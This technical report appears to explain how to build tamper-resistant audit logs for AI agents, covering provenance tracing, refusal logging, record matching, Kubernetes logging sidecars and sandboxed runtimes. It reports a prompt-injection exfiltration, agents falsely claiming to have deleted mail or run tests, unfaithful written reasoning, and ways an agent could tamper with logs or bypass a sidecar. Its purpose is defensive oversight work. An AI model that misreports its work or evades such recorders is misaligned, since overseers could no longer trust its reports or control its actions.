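A second language model checks the linked record for suspicious sequences. In one test, hidden text on a web page induced a programming agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 3.4, 4.9 and 0.4 per cent longer with AgentSight, an average of 2.9 per cent.

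The clues work less well when an action comes later. Suppose the invoice agent writes a script and schedules it to run in an hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so the script's process doesn't descend from the agent, and the time window has closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to any process that the agent starts, to the files that process writes, and to any process that later opens or runs those files. In a test, a scheduled script's network connection still carried the label of the exchange in which the agent had written the script. AgentLoupe also connected an instruction that one session had saved in a file to a later session that acted on it.

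AgentLoupe slowed three programming tasks by 4.5, 8.0 and 7.7 per cent. On the same machine, AgentSight slowed them by 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 per cent, so following labels slows the tasks by up to about six percentage points more. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels are wrong. Labels can spread too widely, for example when many processes read one labelled file. To limit this, AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent prompt and keeps a link to the old one.

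Agent-Warden also follows an agent's influence through files, but it does not read the model traffic, so it could show that a later process used a file from the agent but not which request led to that file. In tests by Cui and colleagues, it added between 0.2 and 3.5 per cent to running time and reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. On the same task, Langfuse could no longer follow the chain when a program outside the agent read the file. Agent-Warden keeps its labels in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts. Storing them on disk would prevent this but add some overhead.

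### Refused actions

Suppose the payment gateway blocks payments to any account that isn't in the ledger. It would block the payment to the account ending in 7746, and the bank would have no record of the attempt because the request never arrived. Docker (2026), which sells software that enforces rules on agents, argues that nothing outside the point of enforcement can observe an action that is denied or waiting for a person's approval. This is a little too strong, since the harness and the model gateway may have the request and an error message. But they may not have the rule that blocked the request, and a vague error could equally mean that the network failed. The component that blocks an action should therefore record the request, the rule and the decision.

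A refusal can change how an agent's later actions should be interpreted. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of only completed actions would show one approved email, and an auditor could not tell whether the agent had followed the rules from the start or had found a way around them. Similarly, four payments of £2,100 look ordinary unless the log also shows that the gateway had just refused one of £8,400 for being too large.

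Some recorders omit refusals or their details on purpose. Agent-Warden records only operations that succeed, because a failed attempt to read a file passes no data to the process. That makes sense for tracing data, but a company that uses Agent-Warden needs another record of denied access. Docker's records include denials but no prompts, outputs or parameter values. A payment gateway record with the same limits would show that the gateway had refused a payment, but not the account number.

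### The model's account of its actions

The model's written reasoning is worth logging as the agent's own statement, but it can leave out things that influenced the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Chen and colleagues gave models hints along with questions. The models disclosed using a hint in well under 20 per cent of cases. An investigator can therefore use written reasoning to find misconduct, but cannot rule out misconduct because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

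The reports that agents write after a task can be wrong too. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to clean up a mailbox. It used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had searched the text of the test files and never run them. Overstated success accounts for 69.3 per cent of the false claims by programming agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), though this figure doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work.

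Logs should use separate fields for what the model requested, what the gateway sent and what the agent later reported. If the invoice agent writes "I checked the ledger before paying", the entry proves only that the model produced that sentence. The ledger's query log would show whether the agent had checked.

### Matching records from two positions

To compare two records, an investigator needs to know which entries describe the same event. The best way to match them is by a shared call number. Without one, the investigator has to rely on the amount, the account and the approximate time, which may fit several payments.

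Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, a paper that also promotes Metere's own software, gives a simple way to classify mismatches. Let *B* be the payments in the bank's record and *L* the successful payments in the agent's log. The investigator looks for entries in *B* that are missing from *L*, written *B* \ *L*, and for entries in *L* that are missing from *B*, written *L* \ *B*. If both are empty, the records agree. Otherwise there are three cases:

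| Mismatch | Example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Only *B* \ *L* has entries | The bank has a payment that the log lacks | The agent used a route the log does not cover; the log lost an entry; the log marked the payment as failed although the money went out; somebody else used the key |
| Only *L* \ *B* has entries | The log has a payment that the bank lacks | The harness logged a request as a completed payment; somebody invented the entry; the bank has not processed the payment yet |
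| Both have entries | The log has an account ending in 2291, the bank one ending in 7746 | Software sent the money to the wrong account; somebody altered the log; one payment is missing from the log and another entry is false |

Metere's comparison uses only the type of action and its target. For payments, the company should add the amount, because otherwise payments of £8,400 and £4,800 to the same account would match. It should also add the call number, which helps to distinguish one diverted payment from two unrelated errors.

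Dai and colleagues tested two-way matching on records from programming agents. They compared each harness's record with an outside record of model traffic, processes and files, using rules fixed before the runs. They detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Language models that had only the harness's record did much worse. On an earlier set, one flagged 49 per cent of altered records and 5 per cent of unaltered ones, while another flagged 85 per cent of altered records and 42 per cent of unaltered ones.

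The number of false alarms depends on how well the matching rules allow for ordinary differences between records from different positions. In another test by Dai and colleagues, matching found 109 of 115 alterations but at first also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms arose because the harness had logged the last tool result of a run without sending it back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, only one false alarm remained. A company should therefore try its matching rules on ordinary runs before treating every mismatch as suspicious.

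Two records also help little if the component under suspicion supplied the information in both. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them, so the record of model traffic contained the same false results. But the outside recorder had also saved each test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. The exit codes revealed the false results in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, and flagged none of the 14 control runs.

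The same reasoning applies when the invoice agent's log contains an altered ledger answer. If somebody changes 2291 to 7746 in that log after the run, the model gateway's log still has the original answer. If the harness changes it before passing it to the model, both logs contain 7746, and the investigator needs the ledger's own record.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. An auditor compares the agent's log with the logs of the mail gateway and the server that issues approvals. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the approval server's complete log contains no approval. That email disproves the claim that the firm followed its rule. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every such email to an approval.

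For another email in the same example, the agent's log lacks an identifier and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. The auditor cannot conclude that nobody approved the email, because the approval may have been in the lost log. The mail gateway also lists four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unrecorded route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the mail gateway record which program sent each email, which would help show which of these happened.

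In the Marlow Paper case, if the model took the account number from a fraudulent email, the model gateway, the payment gateway and the bank would all record £8,400 going to the account ending in 7746. These matching records would show that the payment went out as the model had requested, which would rule out an error by the payment software or the bank. To find the error, the investigator would have to compare the payment with the supplier's entry in the ledger, where the account number ends in 2291.

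## How a logging sidecar gives the agent write-only access

The records of the Marlow Paper payment are good evidence only if the agent could not have edited them. In a Kubernetes pod, engineers usually separate a recorder from the agent by running the recorder as a sidecar. But they developed sidecars for programs they trusted, and the standard version lets the program edit its own log.

### The logsaver

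In *Design patterns for container-based distributed systems* (2016), Burns and Oppenheimer describe ways of combining containers that they had seen engineers use repeatedly. They call the sidecar the most common way to combine several containers on one machine. Their main example, which they say is common at Google, is a web server paired with a "logsaver" container. The server writes its log to the local disk, and the logsaver reads it and streams it to storage elsewhere in the cluster.

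Programmers could build the same function into the web server. Burns and Oppenheimer give five reasons for using a separate container:

- **Resources:** operators can set limits for each container, so the logsaver can run on processor time that the web server leaves spare.
- **Packaging:** two teams can write and test the two programs separately.
- **Reuse:** one logsaver works beside any program that produces logs.
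- **Failure containment:** the web server keeps serving pages if the logsaver fails.
- **Deployment:** operators can upgrade either program without the other, though they then have more combinations of versions to test.

Burns and Oppenheimer do not discuss whether the main container might tamper with its log, and two of the benefits they list become drawbacks for an audit log. A recorder that gets only spare processor time will fall behind when the agent is busiest. If the agent keeps running after its recorder fails, it acts without a record. A company that uses the pattern for auditing should reserve processor time for the recorder and decide in advance whether a failed recorder stops the agent. Separate packaging is more useful here than it was for web servers, because it lets people who do not run the agent write and maintain its recorder.

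### The shared file

Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* gives an example much like the logsaver. A pod contains an application and a sidecar named logshipper, and both mount the same emptyDir volume. The application adds a line to a file on that volume every second. The logshipper runs `tail`, which prints new lines as they appear, and the node saves its output.

Neither container mounts the volume as read-only, so the application can do anything to the log file that the sidecar can. In another example on the same page, the application writes with `>` instead of `>>`, which discards the file's previous contents. This does no harm there because the example writes only one line. But older log lines survive only if the application uses a command that keeps them.

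Changing the mounts does not fix this, because Kubernetes has no append-only mount. A read-only mount in the sidecar still lets the application change the file, and a read-only mount in the application stops it from logging to the file at all.

The application still cannot take back a line once the sidecar has forwarded it, and a later change to the file would make the two copies disagree. The lines at risk are those the sidecar has not read yet, for instance because it is restarting. The sidecar's own working files may also be at risk. In another example from Kubernetes, the sidecar runs a log collector called fluentd, which tracks how far it has read in a small file on the shared volume. An application that damaged that file, even by accident, could make fluentd skip lines or send them twice. Operators can avoid this by keeping the tracking file on a volume that only the sidecar mounts.

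Operators could also set Linux's append-only flag, as Pirch and colleagues suggest for agents' logs. Setting or removing the flag takes a privilege that neither container should have. The flag also blocks renaming, so it interferes with log rotation, which normally renames full files. It therefore suits a permanent server better than a disposable pod.

Logs described as "append-only" are not always protected by file permissions. *AgentTrace* (2026) presents a Python package for logging agents and calls its logs append-only, but the package runs inside the agent's own process. Even if the package only adds lines, other code running under the same user account could still shorten the file. Telling the agent in its prompt to leave the log alone is even weaker protection. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any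 dangerous action, then asked them to rule on a set of proposed operations. They allowed 78.1 per cent of the dangerous ones. The test did not measure how often an agent would alter its log, but it is a good reason not to rely on instructions.

### Write-only access, operation by operation

Write-only access is permission to add records without being able to read, change, reorder or delete those already written. Ordinary Linux file permissions cannot express it. Write permission on a file covers adding, overwriting and cutting short alike, and write permission on a directory covers renaming and deleting the files in it. To find out whether a design gives an agent write-only access, an engineer has to check each operation:

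| Operation | With write-only access | If the design gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Allowed | The agent's own account is missing from the log |
| Read | Refused | The agent can see other runs' emails and bank details, and learn what the recorder notices |
| Overwrite | Refused | An account ending in 7746 can become one ending in 2291 |
| Truncate (cut short) | Refused | The most recent records can disappear |
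| Delete | Refused | The whole log can disappear |
| Rename | Refused | The records survive where nobody looks for them, and another file can take the log's name |
| Reconfigure | Refused | Old records survive, but new ones may never exist |

Reconfiguring the log is easy to overlook because it doesn't change any existing records. Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running agents, has audit logging on by default, but according to Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, a setting in each component's configuration turns it off. The platform then still enforces its access rules but no longer records its decisions. An agent with write-only access must not be able to change settings like this, including the log's destination and retention period.

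Many agents look back at their earlier steps to resume work after a crash, but they cannot use the log for this if the sidecar refuses reads. The simple solution is to let the agent keep its own working notes and not treat them as evidence.

### Four channels from the agent to the log

A shared file fails on every operation except append. Three other channels do better.

Standard output is the stream where a program prints its ordinary messages. The container runtime, which starts containers on the node, captures this stream and by default saves it in a directory on the node. The agent's container has no access to that directory unless somebody mounts it, so the agent cannot change a line after printing it. For an application with a single log file, Kubernetes recommends standard output over a streaming sidecar, partly because saving the lines twice can double the storage needed. Solace Agent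 Mesh sends its audit records to standard error, a similar stream, and one collector on each node can forward them without a sidecar.

The drawback is that the stream doesn't reliably identify the source of each line. Debugging messages and audit records arrive together, and a shell command that the harness starts may inherit the stream and print to it. The node also keeps only a limited amount of output, so the collector has to forward lines before newer ones replace them.

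A socket is a connection through which one program sends messages to another. The sidecar listens on the socket and stores each message where only it has access. The sidecar can limit the agent to one operation, adding a record, so that the agent cannot change or delete records through it. It can also add information to each message. Many Linux machines already collect logs this way through the journal, which is part of the system manager systemd. According to systemd's documentation, the journal adds certain fields that the sending program cannot alter, including the sender's process and user IDs. For text that the journal captures from standard output, those IDs may belong to a parent of the process that wrote it, so a direct connection identifies the sender more precisely.

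A single sidecar also prevents accidental loss of records. Jing found that 9.66 per cent of records silently vanished when two programs wrote to one log file at the same time, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. If the programs send their records to one sidecar instead, it can write them one at a time.

A recording proxy is a gateway inside the agent's own pod that logs each request before relaying it. It accepts no log entries from the agent, so the agent can put a payment in the log only by requesting one. The proxy is a variant of what Burns and Oppenheimer call an ambassador, a container that relays the main container's network traffic. In their example, an application connects to what looks like one local server, and the ambassador spreads its requests over several machines. A recording proxy must be able to read each request, so the agent sends it unencrypted inside the pod and the proxy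 encrypts it for the bank. Like any gateway, it doesn't record traffic that takes another route.

| Can the agent… | Shared file | Standard output | Socket to the sidecar | Recording proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by making a request |
| Read? | Yes | No, unless it has Kubernetes permission to read logs | No | No |
| Overwrite or truncate? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete or rename? | Yes | No | No | No |
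| Reconfigure? | If it can edit the pod or the sidecar's files on the volume | If it can edit the pod or node | If it can edit the pod | If it can edit the pod |
| Choose the wording of an entry? | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from what the sidecar adds | Only the contents of its request |

The invoice agent needs two of these. Payments should go through a proxy, because the company wants a record of them that does not depend on the harness reporting them accurately. The model's reasoning and the harness's own notes should go through a socket, because no component outside the harness would otherwise have them in that form. One sidecar can do both jobs, and standard output remains available for debugging.

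### A hardened pod for the invoice agent

The original pod had one container, which held all the keys. A manifest is the configuration file Kubernetes uses to create a pod. The one below adds a recorder and moves the bank key into it. The container images and the recorder's commands are invented, and a real manifest would have more settings.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: invoice-agent
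  namespace: invoices
spec:
  serviceAccountName: invoice-pod
  automountServiceAccountToken: false   # 5: no Kubernetes token by default
  initContainers:
  - name: recorder
    image: registry.example/recorder:1.4
    restartPolicy: Always               # 4: a sidecar, started first
    startupProbe:
      exec: {command: ["/recorder", "ready"]}
    securityContext:
      runAsUser: 2000                   # 2: the recorder's own user
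      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
    volumeMounts:                       # 3: keys mounted only here
    - {name: store-token, mountPath: /keys/store, readOnly: true}
    - {name: bank-key, mountPath: /keys/bank, readOnly: true}
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.example/invoice-agent:7.2
    env:
    - {name: PAYMENT_URL, value: "http://127.0.0.1:9000"}
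    securityContext:
      runAsUser: 1000                   # 2: a different user
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
    volumeMounts:                       # 1: work space, no log volume
    - {name: scratch, mountPath: /work}
  volumes:
  - name: scratch
    emptyDir: {}
  - name: bank-key
    secret: {secretName: bank-key}
  - name: store-token
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
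          audience: log-store
          expirationSeconds: 3600
          path: token
```

The agent and the recorder share no log volume. The agent can write to a scratch volume, where it unpacks invoices, but the recorder does not mount it. The two containers communicate only through port 9000 on the pod's local address, which the recorder uses for both payments and the harness's notes.

**2. The agent runs as user 1000 and the recorder as user 2000.** A container's own user setting overrides any default user set for the pod, as Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container* shows. Neither user is the administrator, and the `allowPrivilegeEscalation` lines stop a program from gaining more privileges than the program that started it.

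Running the containers as separate users matters most if someone later lets them see each other's processes. This option is off by default. Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod* suggests it for log-handling sidecars, and *KEP-495*, the Kubernetes proposal that introduced it, gives the example of a sidecar that signals a program after rotating its logs. The option exposes each container's files and any passwords in its environment to the other container, protected only by ordinary Unix permissions. A recorder that receives its records over a socket doesn't need this option.

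**3. Keys only in the recorder.** Only the recorder mounts the bank key, so every payment has to go through it. It alone also mounts a token for the log store, the service that keeps the finished records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which proposes signed records of agents' work, likewise keeps the log store and the signing key outside the tools that the agent can call. If the company also moved the model provider's key into the recorder, the recorder would handle every prompt and reply.

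The token is safer than a permanent password. Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes* explains that each token specifies an intended recipient, here the log store, and that any other service should reject it. This token expires after an hour, and Kubernetes replaces it automatically. However, Kubernetes guarantees that the token file is restricted to a single user only when all the pod's containers run as that user, which they don't in this pod. Instead, the agent can't read the token because its container doesn't mount it.

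**4. The recorder starts first.** Kubernetes treats a container as a sidecar if it is listed under `initContainers` with `restartPolicy: Always`. It starts sidecars before the main container and stops them afterwards, so the recorder is running for the agent's first call and normally for its last, though a rushed shutdown can still lose records. Listing the recorder as an ordinary second container does not guarantee this order. The startup probe makes Kubernetes wait until the recorder reports that it is ready, not just until its process starts. These sidecars became a stable feature in Kubernetes 1.33.

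**5. The agent has no permission to edit its pod.** If it could, it could replace the recorder's image, and Kubernetes would restart only the recorder while the agent kept working. By default, Kubernetes gives each container a token for the API server. The manifest turns this off, as Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends.

Permission to create new pods is nearly as powerful. A new pod can mount any secret in its namespace (a named section of the cluster), including the bank key. Kubernetes advises operators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak. The invoice agent should therefore have its own namespace, and neither the agent nor the people who run it should be able to create pods there. All five steps also assume that the kernel keeps the two containers apart, even though they share a pod.

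### From the recorder to locked storage

With this pod in place, the payment to the account ending in 7746 would go as follows:

1. The harness sends call 88 to the recorder: £8,400, the account number and the reference Marlow Paper 3107.
2. The recorder creates a record of the request and adds the time, the run number and the next sequence number, say 412.
3. It sends record 412 to the log store and waits for confirmation.
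4. It sends the payment to the bank with the bank key.
5. It stores the bank's answer as record 413.
6. It passes the answer back to the harness.

The recorder writes two records because it might crash between sending the payment and receiving the answer. Record 412 would then show that a payment may have gone out. Waiting for the log store delays each payment slightly, which hardly matters for invoices. If an agent makes thousands of calls a minute, the recorder might need to send records in batches, and a crash could lose those still in its memory.

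The log store should not let the recorder delete anything either, because a faulty or compromised recorder could otherwise erase the whole history. The recorder needs permission only to add objects. For audit trails that an organisation has to keep, AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends Object Lock in Compliance mode, a feature of Amazon's S3 storage service. In this mode, nobody can delete a stored object before a set date, and even the administrator of the company's Amazon account cannot remove the lock or bring the date forward.

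Object Lock works by keeping versions, so if the recorder uploads a different record 412, S3 stores it as a new version and keeps the original. An ordinary delete command hides the object but leaves the locked version in place. An investigator should ask for every version, since the current one may not be the original.

Because nobody can shorten the lock on the log, it is important to decide beforehand what to record. AWS suggests removing personal information before storing anything, and keeping compliance logs for one to seven years, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and debugging logs for 7 to 14 days. The invoice agent's payment records have to keep the payee's account number, but the full text of suppliers' emails could go into a separate store with a shorter lock.

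### False entries and log injection

An agent with write-only access can still log false information. If the invoice agent sends the recorder a note about a ledger check it never made, the log store will keep that note for seven years. Protecting a log doesn't make it complete either, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident audit trails, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

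The recorder can fill in some fields itself, which limits what the agent can falsify. If the company starts a new pod for every run, the recorder can take the run number from its own configuration. If the agent then labels a note "run 5530" during run 5531, the recorder still files it under 5531. The recorder also takes the time from its own clock, so the agent cannot backdate a note. If the harness sends a time too, the recorder can keep it in a separate field, and a large difference between the two times would be worth investigating.

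Sequence numbers fix the order of entries. If the agent pays at 10:42 and sends its note about checking the ledger at 10:45, the note gets a higher number than the payment, so the agent cannot later make the check appear to have come first. Solace Agent Mesh numbers its audit events from 1 each time a process starts and adds a random process identifier to distinguish events from different runs. Its numbers come from the component that reports the event, whereas in the hardened pod the recorder, which the agent does not control, assigns them.

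The recorder should also mark each entry's source, using "observed" for the payment, which it relayed itself, and "reported" for the note about the ledger, which the harness sent.

Some false entries come from outside the agent, through log injection. If a log is plain text with one record per line, a line break inside a value starts what looks like a new record. A fraudster could put a line break in an invoice's reference field, followed by text in the log's format, and a reader would see an extra entry that the recorder never made. This works even if neither the agent nor the recorder falsifies anything, because the fraudster's text reaches the log as ordinary data.

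The remedy is to encode values so that they cannot be mistaken for the structure of the log. JSON, a common text format for data, puts each text value in quotation marks and writes a line break inside it as `\n`, so the whole reference stays in its field. Solace's audit logger checks at startup that its output is JSON and warns the operator if it is not, since user names and tool names in its records can come from outsiders. Programs that later display or forward the log also have to treat values as data, because a viewer that turns the records back into plain lines can bring the false entry back.

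### Adding the sidecar automatically

A single manifest describes both the agent and its recorder in the hardened pod, so whoever deploys the agent could leave the recorder out, perhaps just by copying an old file. Kubernetes can prevent this with a mutating admission webhook, a program that can change each new pod's configuration before Kubernetes creates the pod. The logging team runs the webhook, which adds the recorder to each agent's pod. *AGNT2* (2026), a proposed blockchain network for agents, uses a webhook to add its sidecar to every pod in namespaces with a certain label, so operators don't have to configure thousands of agents one by one.

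*Agent Trust Enforcement for Autonomous AI Systems* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a webhook that adds a sidecar to record and control what agents do. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the IETF, and not a standard or the work of an IETF group. The draft is dated August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Sharif's company, CyberSecAI, supplies the draft's default sidecar.

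In Sharif's design, the webhook looks for a label on the namespace, an annotation (a short note) on the pod, or a setting such as `OPENAI_API_KEY` that suggests the pod calls a model. If the webhook is unavailable, Kubernetes refuses to create the pod, so an outage cannot let an agent start without a sidecar. The sidecar runs as its own user with a read-only file system, and it holds the credentials that the agent would otherwise have. Its three gates handle requests to models, databases and other services. Each gate checks requests against a policy, refuses any that the policy does not permit, and records every decision. The sidecar signs each record and links it to the previous one in a hash chain. For a model call, it must save the record to disk before the agent gets the answer.

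This covers most of the hardened pod's manual configuration, and it also records refusals. The company would still need to change or add several things for the invoice agent.

The records contain a hash of each request instead of the request itself, so investigators could read the account number only if the company also stored the request.

By default, the sidecar keeps its records on a 100-mebibyte emptyDir volume, which Kubernetes deletes along with the pod. Sharif allows for a permanent volume and recommends exporting the records to storage with a retention lock. An audit log needs the permanent volume, the export, or both from the start.

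The person who writes the agent's manifest can still exclude the recorder, because a pod annotation that declines the sidecar overrides every method of detection. Sharif recommends further admission rules to restrict who may use that annotation. The namespace label needs similar protection, because Kubernetes warns that anyone with permission to modify a namespace can change its labels, and that anyone who controls a mutating webhook can alter the objects that pass through it. Only the people who administer the log should have those permissions.

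The draft lists several incidents as reasons for the design, but its accounts of them are less reliable than its technical content. In one account, a single agent escaped from the Hugging Face container it was running in, in July 2026. If this is the attack that METR and OpenAI investigated, the account is wrong, because that attack involved hundreds of agents and came from OpenAI's systems.

The hardest part of the design is making sure the agent's traffic goes through the sidecar. Sharif suggests either setting environment variables that tell programs to use a proxy, which a program can ignore, or having the kernel redirect the traffic, which works even if the program ignores those variables. Sharif also recommends a Kubernetes network policy that lets the agent's container connect only to the sidecar's port. But Kubernetes applies network policies to whole pods, so this rule would cut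 off the sidecar too, and a second rule that let the sidecar reach the bank would also let the agent reach it. The company can instead write the kernel's redirection rules so that they apply only to the agent's user account, or run the recorder in a separate pod with its own network policy.

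## Whether a sidecar is out of the agent's reach

The hardened pod keeps the recorder's files and keys out of the agent's container, but the two containers still share a kernel and a network. According to the Kubernetes documentation, they also share an allowance of processor time and memory. By default, they share some of the channels that programs on the same machine use to exchange data.

A trust boundary separates two components when engineers assume that one cannot control the other. The main objection to logging sidecars is that no trust boundary separates containers in the same pod. If that is right, whoever controls the agent's container also controls the sidecar, and its log is little better than one the agent keeps itself.

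### Istio's warning about its own sidecars

Some people who build sidecars support the objection. Istio is widely used open-source software for managing traffic between the programs in a cluster. In its original design, every pod gets a sidecar running a proxy called Envoy. Network rules inside the pod redirect the application's traffic to the proxy, which encrypts it and checks it against the operator's policies. The proxy also holds a private key that it uses to prove the application's identity to other services.

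Istio's *Security Model* describes what an attacker could do after taking over each component. It tells operators to assume that an attacker who controls an application also controls its sidecar. The attacker could tamper with the proxy through its administration interface, or steal the private key and pose as the application from somewhere else. The document treats a compromised sidecar as equivalent to a compromised application because it places both inside one trust boundary.

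Operators also cannot count on the sidecar to handle everything the application sends. Istio redirects incoming TCP traffic (TCP carries most web traffic) to the sidecar but does not guarantee the same for outgoing traffic. Istio's *Security Best Practices* explains that the redirection covers only TCP, so traffic that uses other protocols, such as UDP, bypasses the proxy, and that settings can exempt particular ports. It adds that the application may be able to remove the redirection rules, or stop or replace the proxy, because there is "minimal security boundary between an application and its sidecar proxy".

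Istio does promise that a program cannot bypass another pod's sidecar. So if the company's ledger ran in the same cluster, a sidecar beside the ledger would record the agent's queries more reliably than one beside the agent.

Istio's maintainers mostly assume the worst case, in which the attacker can run any code in the compromised component. In an online shop, that would take a serious break-in, but an agent with a shell tool can run code of its choosing from the start. The warning therefore applies more to such agents than to most applications that use Istio.

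### Which parts of the warning apply to a recorder

Much of the warning still depends on how Istio's proxy works. A sidecar built only to receive records, by comparison, accepts them over a socket, adds a timestamp and a sequence number, and forwards them to the log store with its own token.

This sidecar holds less worth stealing than Istio's proxy, which holds the application's identity. A thief who stole the sidecar's log-store token could add false records but not delete any. The recorder in the hardened pod is a more tempting target because it also holds the bank key. With that key, an agent could pay anyone from any machine that can reach the bank, and only the bank would have a record.

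The Kubernetes documentation suggests splitting a pod to protect a key. In its example, a program handles users' requests and also signs messages. If the operator puts the signing key in a second container, an attacker who finds a way to read files in the first container cannot read the key. The attacker can still try to trick the first container into requesting a signature, which the documentation says "may be harder". Similarly, the invoice agent can still ask the recorder to send £8,400 to the wrong account, but the recorder will log the request. The Kubernetes example only partly supports the hardened pod, because a flaw that lets an outsider read files gives much less access than a shell.

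Containers in a pod share a network, so the agent can connect to any port the sidecar opens, including one meant for the operator. The recorder doesn't need an administration interface if it reads its settings at startup from a file that only its own container mounts. Changing the settings then requires redeploying the recorder. Its one open port should accept only records and payment requests.

The risk that the application stops the proxy is smaller in an ordinary pod than Istio's *Security Best Practices* suggests. It describes the application and the sidecar as sharing a process namespace, the set of processes that a program can list and send signals to. By default, each container in a pod has its own process namespace, so the agent cannot stop the recorder by sending it a signal. Kubernetes developers once planned to make sharing the default for containers run with Docker, but abandoned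 the plan after strong objections, noting that many users wanted the separation as a security boundary inside the pod.

The payment recorder doesn't rely on redirection, because the bank rejects requests made without the key. A sidecar that only receives records doesn't rely on it either, but its log contains only what the harness sends. Istio's warning applies fully to a sidecar meant to catch all of an agent's traffic, whatever the agent does. Withholding network-administration privileges from the agent's container stops the agent from removing the redirection rules, but traffic on protocols and ports that the rules don't cover still bypasses the sidecar.

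Three risks remain for any sidecar. The agent might use so much memory or processor time that the recorder fails or falls behind, so each container needs its own limits. The recorder also has to interpret whatever the agent sends, and a flaw in the code that does this could give the agent control of the recorder. *Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive* (Jackson, Kohavi and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of Envoy's past vulnerabilities were in the code that interprets the contents of traffic, such as web requests. A recorder that accepts a single simple format needs far less of this code. Lastly, a flaw in the kernel could let the agent escape its container.

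### What gVisor and Kata Containers isolate

Sandboxed runtimes address the kernel risk by putting an extra barrier between containers and the node's kernel. Google's Kubernetes service offers two types of sandboxed runtime. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* names AI agents that generate and execute code, "often without supervision", as a reason to use one.

gVisor places a program called the Sentry between the containers and the kernel. When a program in a container opens a file or a network connection, the Sentry handles the system call with its own code. The Sentry itself can make only a restricted set of calls to the node's kernel. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a system call straight through, and its separate code is unlikely to have the same flaws as Linux. An attacker would normally have to break the Sentry first and then the restrictions around it.

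Kata Containers uses a lightweight virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the virtual machine, but still has to break out of it to reach the node.

Kata Containers and gVisor both put their barrier around the whole pod, so it does not separate the agent from a logging sidecar in the same pod. Kata represents each pod as a virtual machine, according to its *Kubernetes support*. Its design documents map each container to a process in that machine, with the guest kernel's ordinary features separating the containers. On the gVisor mailing list, the developer Kevin Krakauer replied to Venkatasubramanian (2024), *Block/arch diagram for pod with multiple containers*, that each pod has a single Sentry and that pods are strongly isolated from one another, but containers in the same pod are not.

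Switching the hardened pod to Kata would put the agent and its recorder in the same virtual machine, because the choice of runtime covers every container in a pod. The operator makes that choice with one field in the pod's configuration, as Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* shows. The *Sandbox API* of containerd, a program that many nodes use to run containers, treats a sandbox as the parent environment of a group of containers. Microsoft, which offers Kata on its Azure cloud, describes the virtual machine as the limit of the damage from a compromised workload, and the sidecar is inside that limit.

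Krakauer confirmed that containers in a gVisor pod still cannot read each other's memory. But the Sentry can read all of their memory, so an agent that took over the Sentry could get the recorder's keys.

gVisor's maintainers also give flaws inside a sandbox a low priority. Security teams follow newly discovered flaws by their CVE numbers, entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the project generally does not consider a flaw critical if its effects stay within one sandbox, and by default assigns it no CVE number. One of its examples is a flaw that lets an ordinary user in the sandbox write to a file reserved for the sandbox's administrator. That policy makes sense for a project whose purpose is to protect the host. But in a pod where the agent and the recorder run as different users, a flaw of this kind could expose the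 log, and a security team that relies on CVE numbers might not hear about it.

Some software can sandbox each container separately. Edera sells container isolation software that runs containers in virtual machines it calls zones. Edera's *Container Isolation and the “VMs vs. Containers” Debate* describes a zone per pod as the default and a zone per container as an option. With most other software, a company that wants the sandbox between the agent and the recorder has to move the recorder out of the pod.

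### A collector or proxy on each node

The cheapest way to log from outside the pod is to run a collector on each node, a single program that gathers the output of every pod there. The collector shares the node with the agent but not the pod's network, volumes or memory allowance. Google's service allows trusted programs such as monitoring tools to run unsandboxed on the same nodes as sandboxed pods, so the company can run the agent inside gVisor and the collector outside it.

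The collector needs a way to get the records out of the sandbox, because by default gVisor keeps an emptyDir volume in the sandbox's memory, where programs on the node cannot read it. The agent can send its records to standard output, or the operator can place a chosen volume on the node with a setting in gVisor's *Containerd Advanced Configuration*. Either way, the collector receives only what the agent's container writes.

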